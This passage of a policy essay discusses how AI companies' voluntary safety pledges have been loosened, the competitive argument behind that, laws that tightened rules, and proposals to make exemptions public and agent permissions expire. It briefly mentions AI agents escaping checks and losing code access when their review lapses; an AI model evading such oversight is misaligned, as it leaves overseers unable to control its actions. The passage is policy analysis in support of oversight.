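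Voluntary pledges are even easier to drop. In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

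The argument for such conditions is serious, because a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But if every company is allowed to relax its rules when a rival does, one careless company can loosen everyone's. A law that binds all the rivals avoids this problem, at least within one country.

Requirements can also become stricter, as the new audit law in Illinois shows. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case followed the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Congress similarly tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, then loosened them ten years later.

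Legislators can make it harder for requirements to weaken unnoticed. Whenever a regulator raises a threshold or grants an exemption, they could require it to publish its reasons and an estimate of how many agents will escape checks as a result. They could also make permissions expire. If nobody completes the training agent's review on time, the agent should lose access to the code until somebody does.
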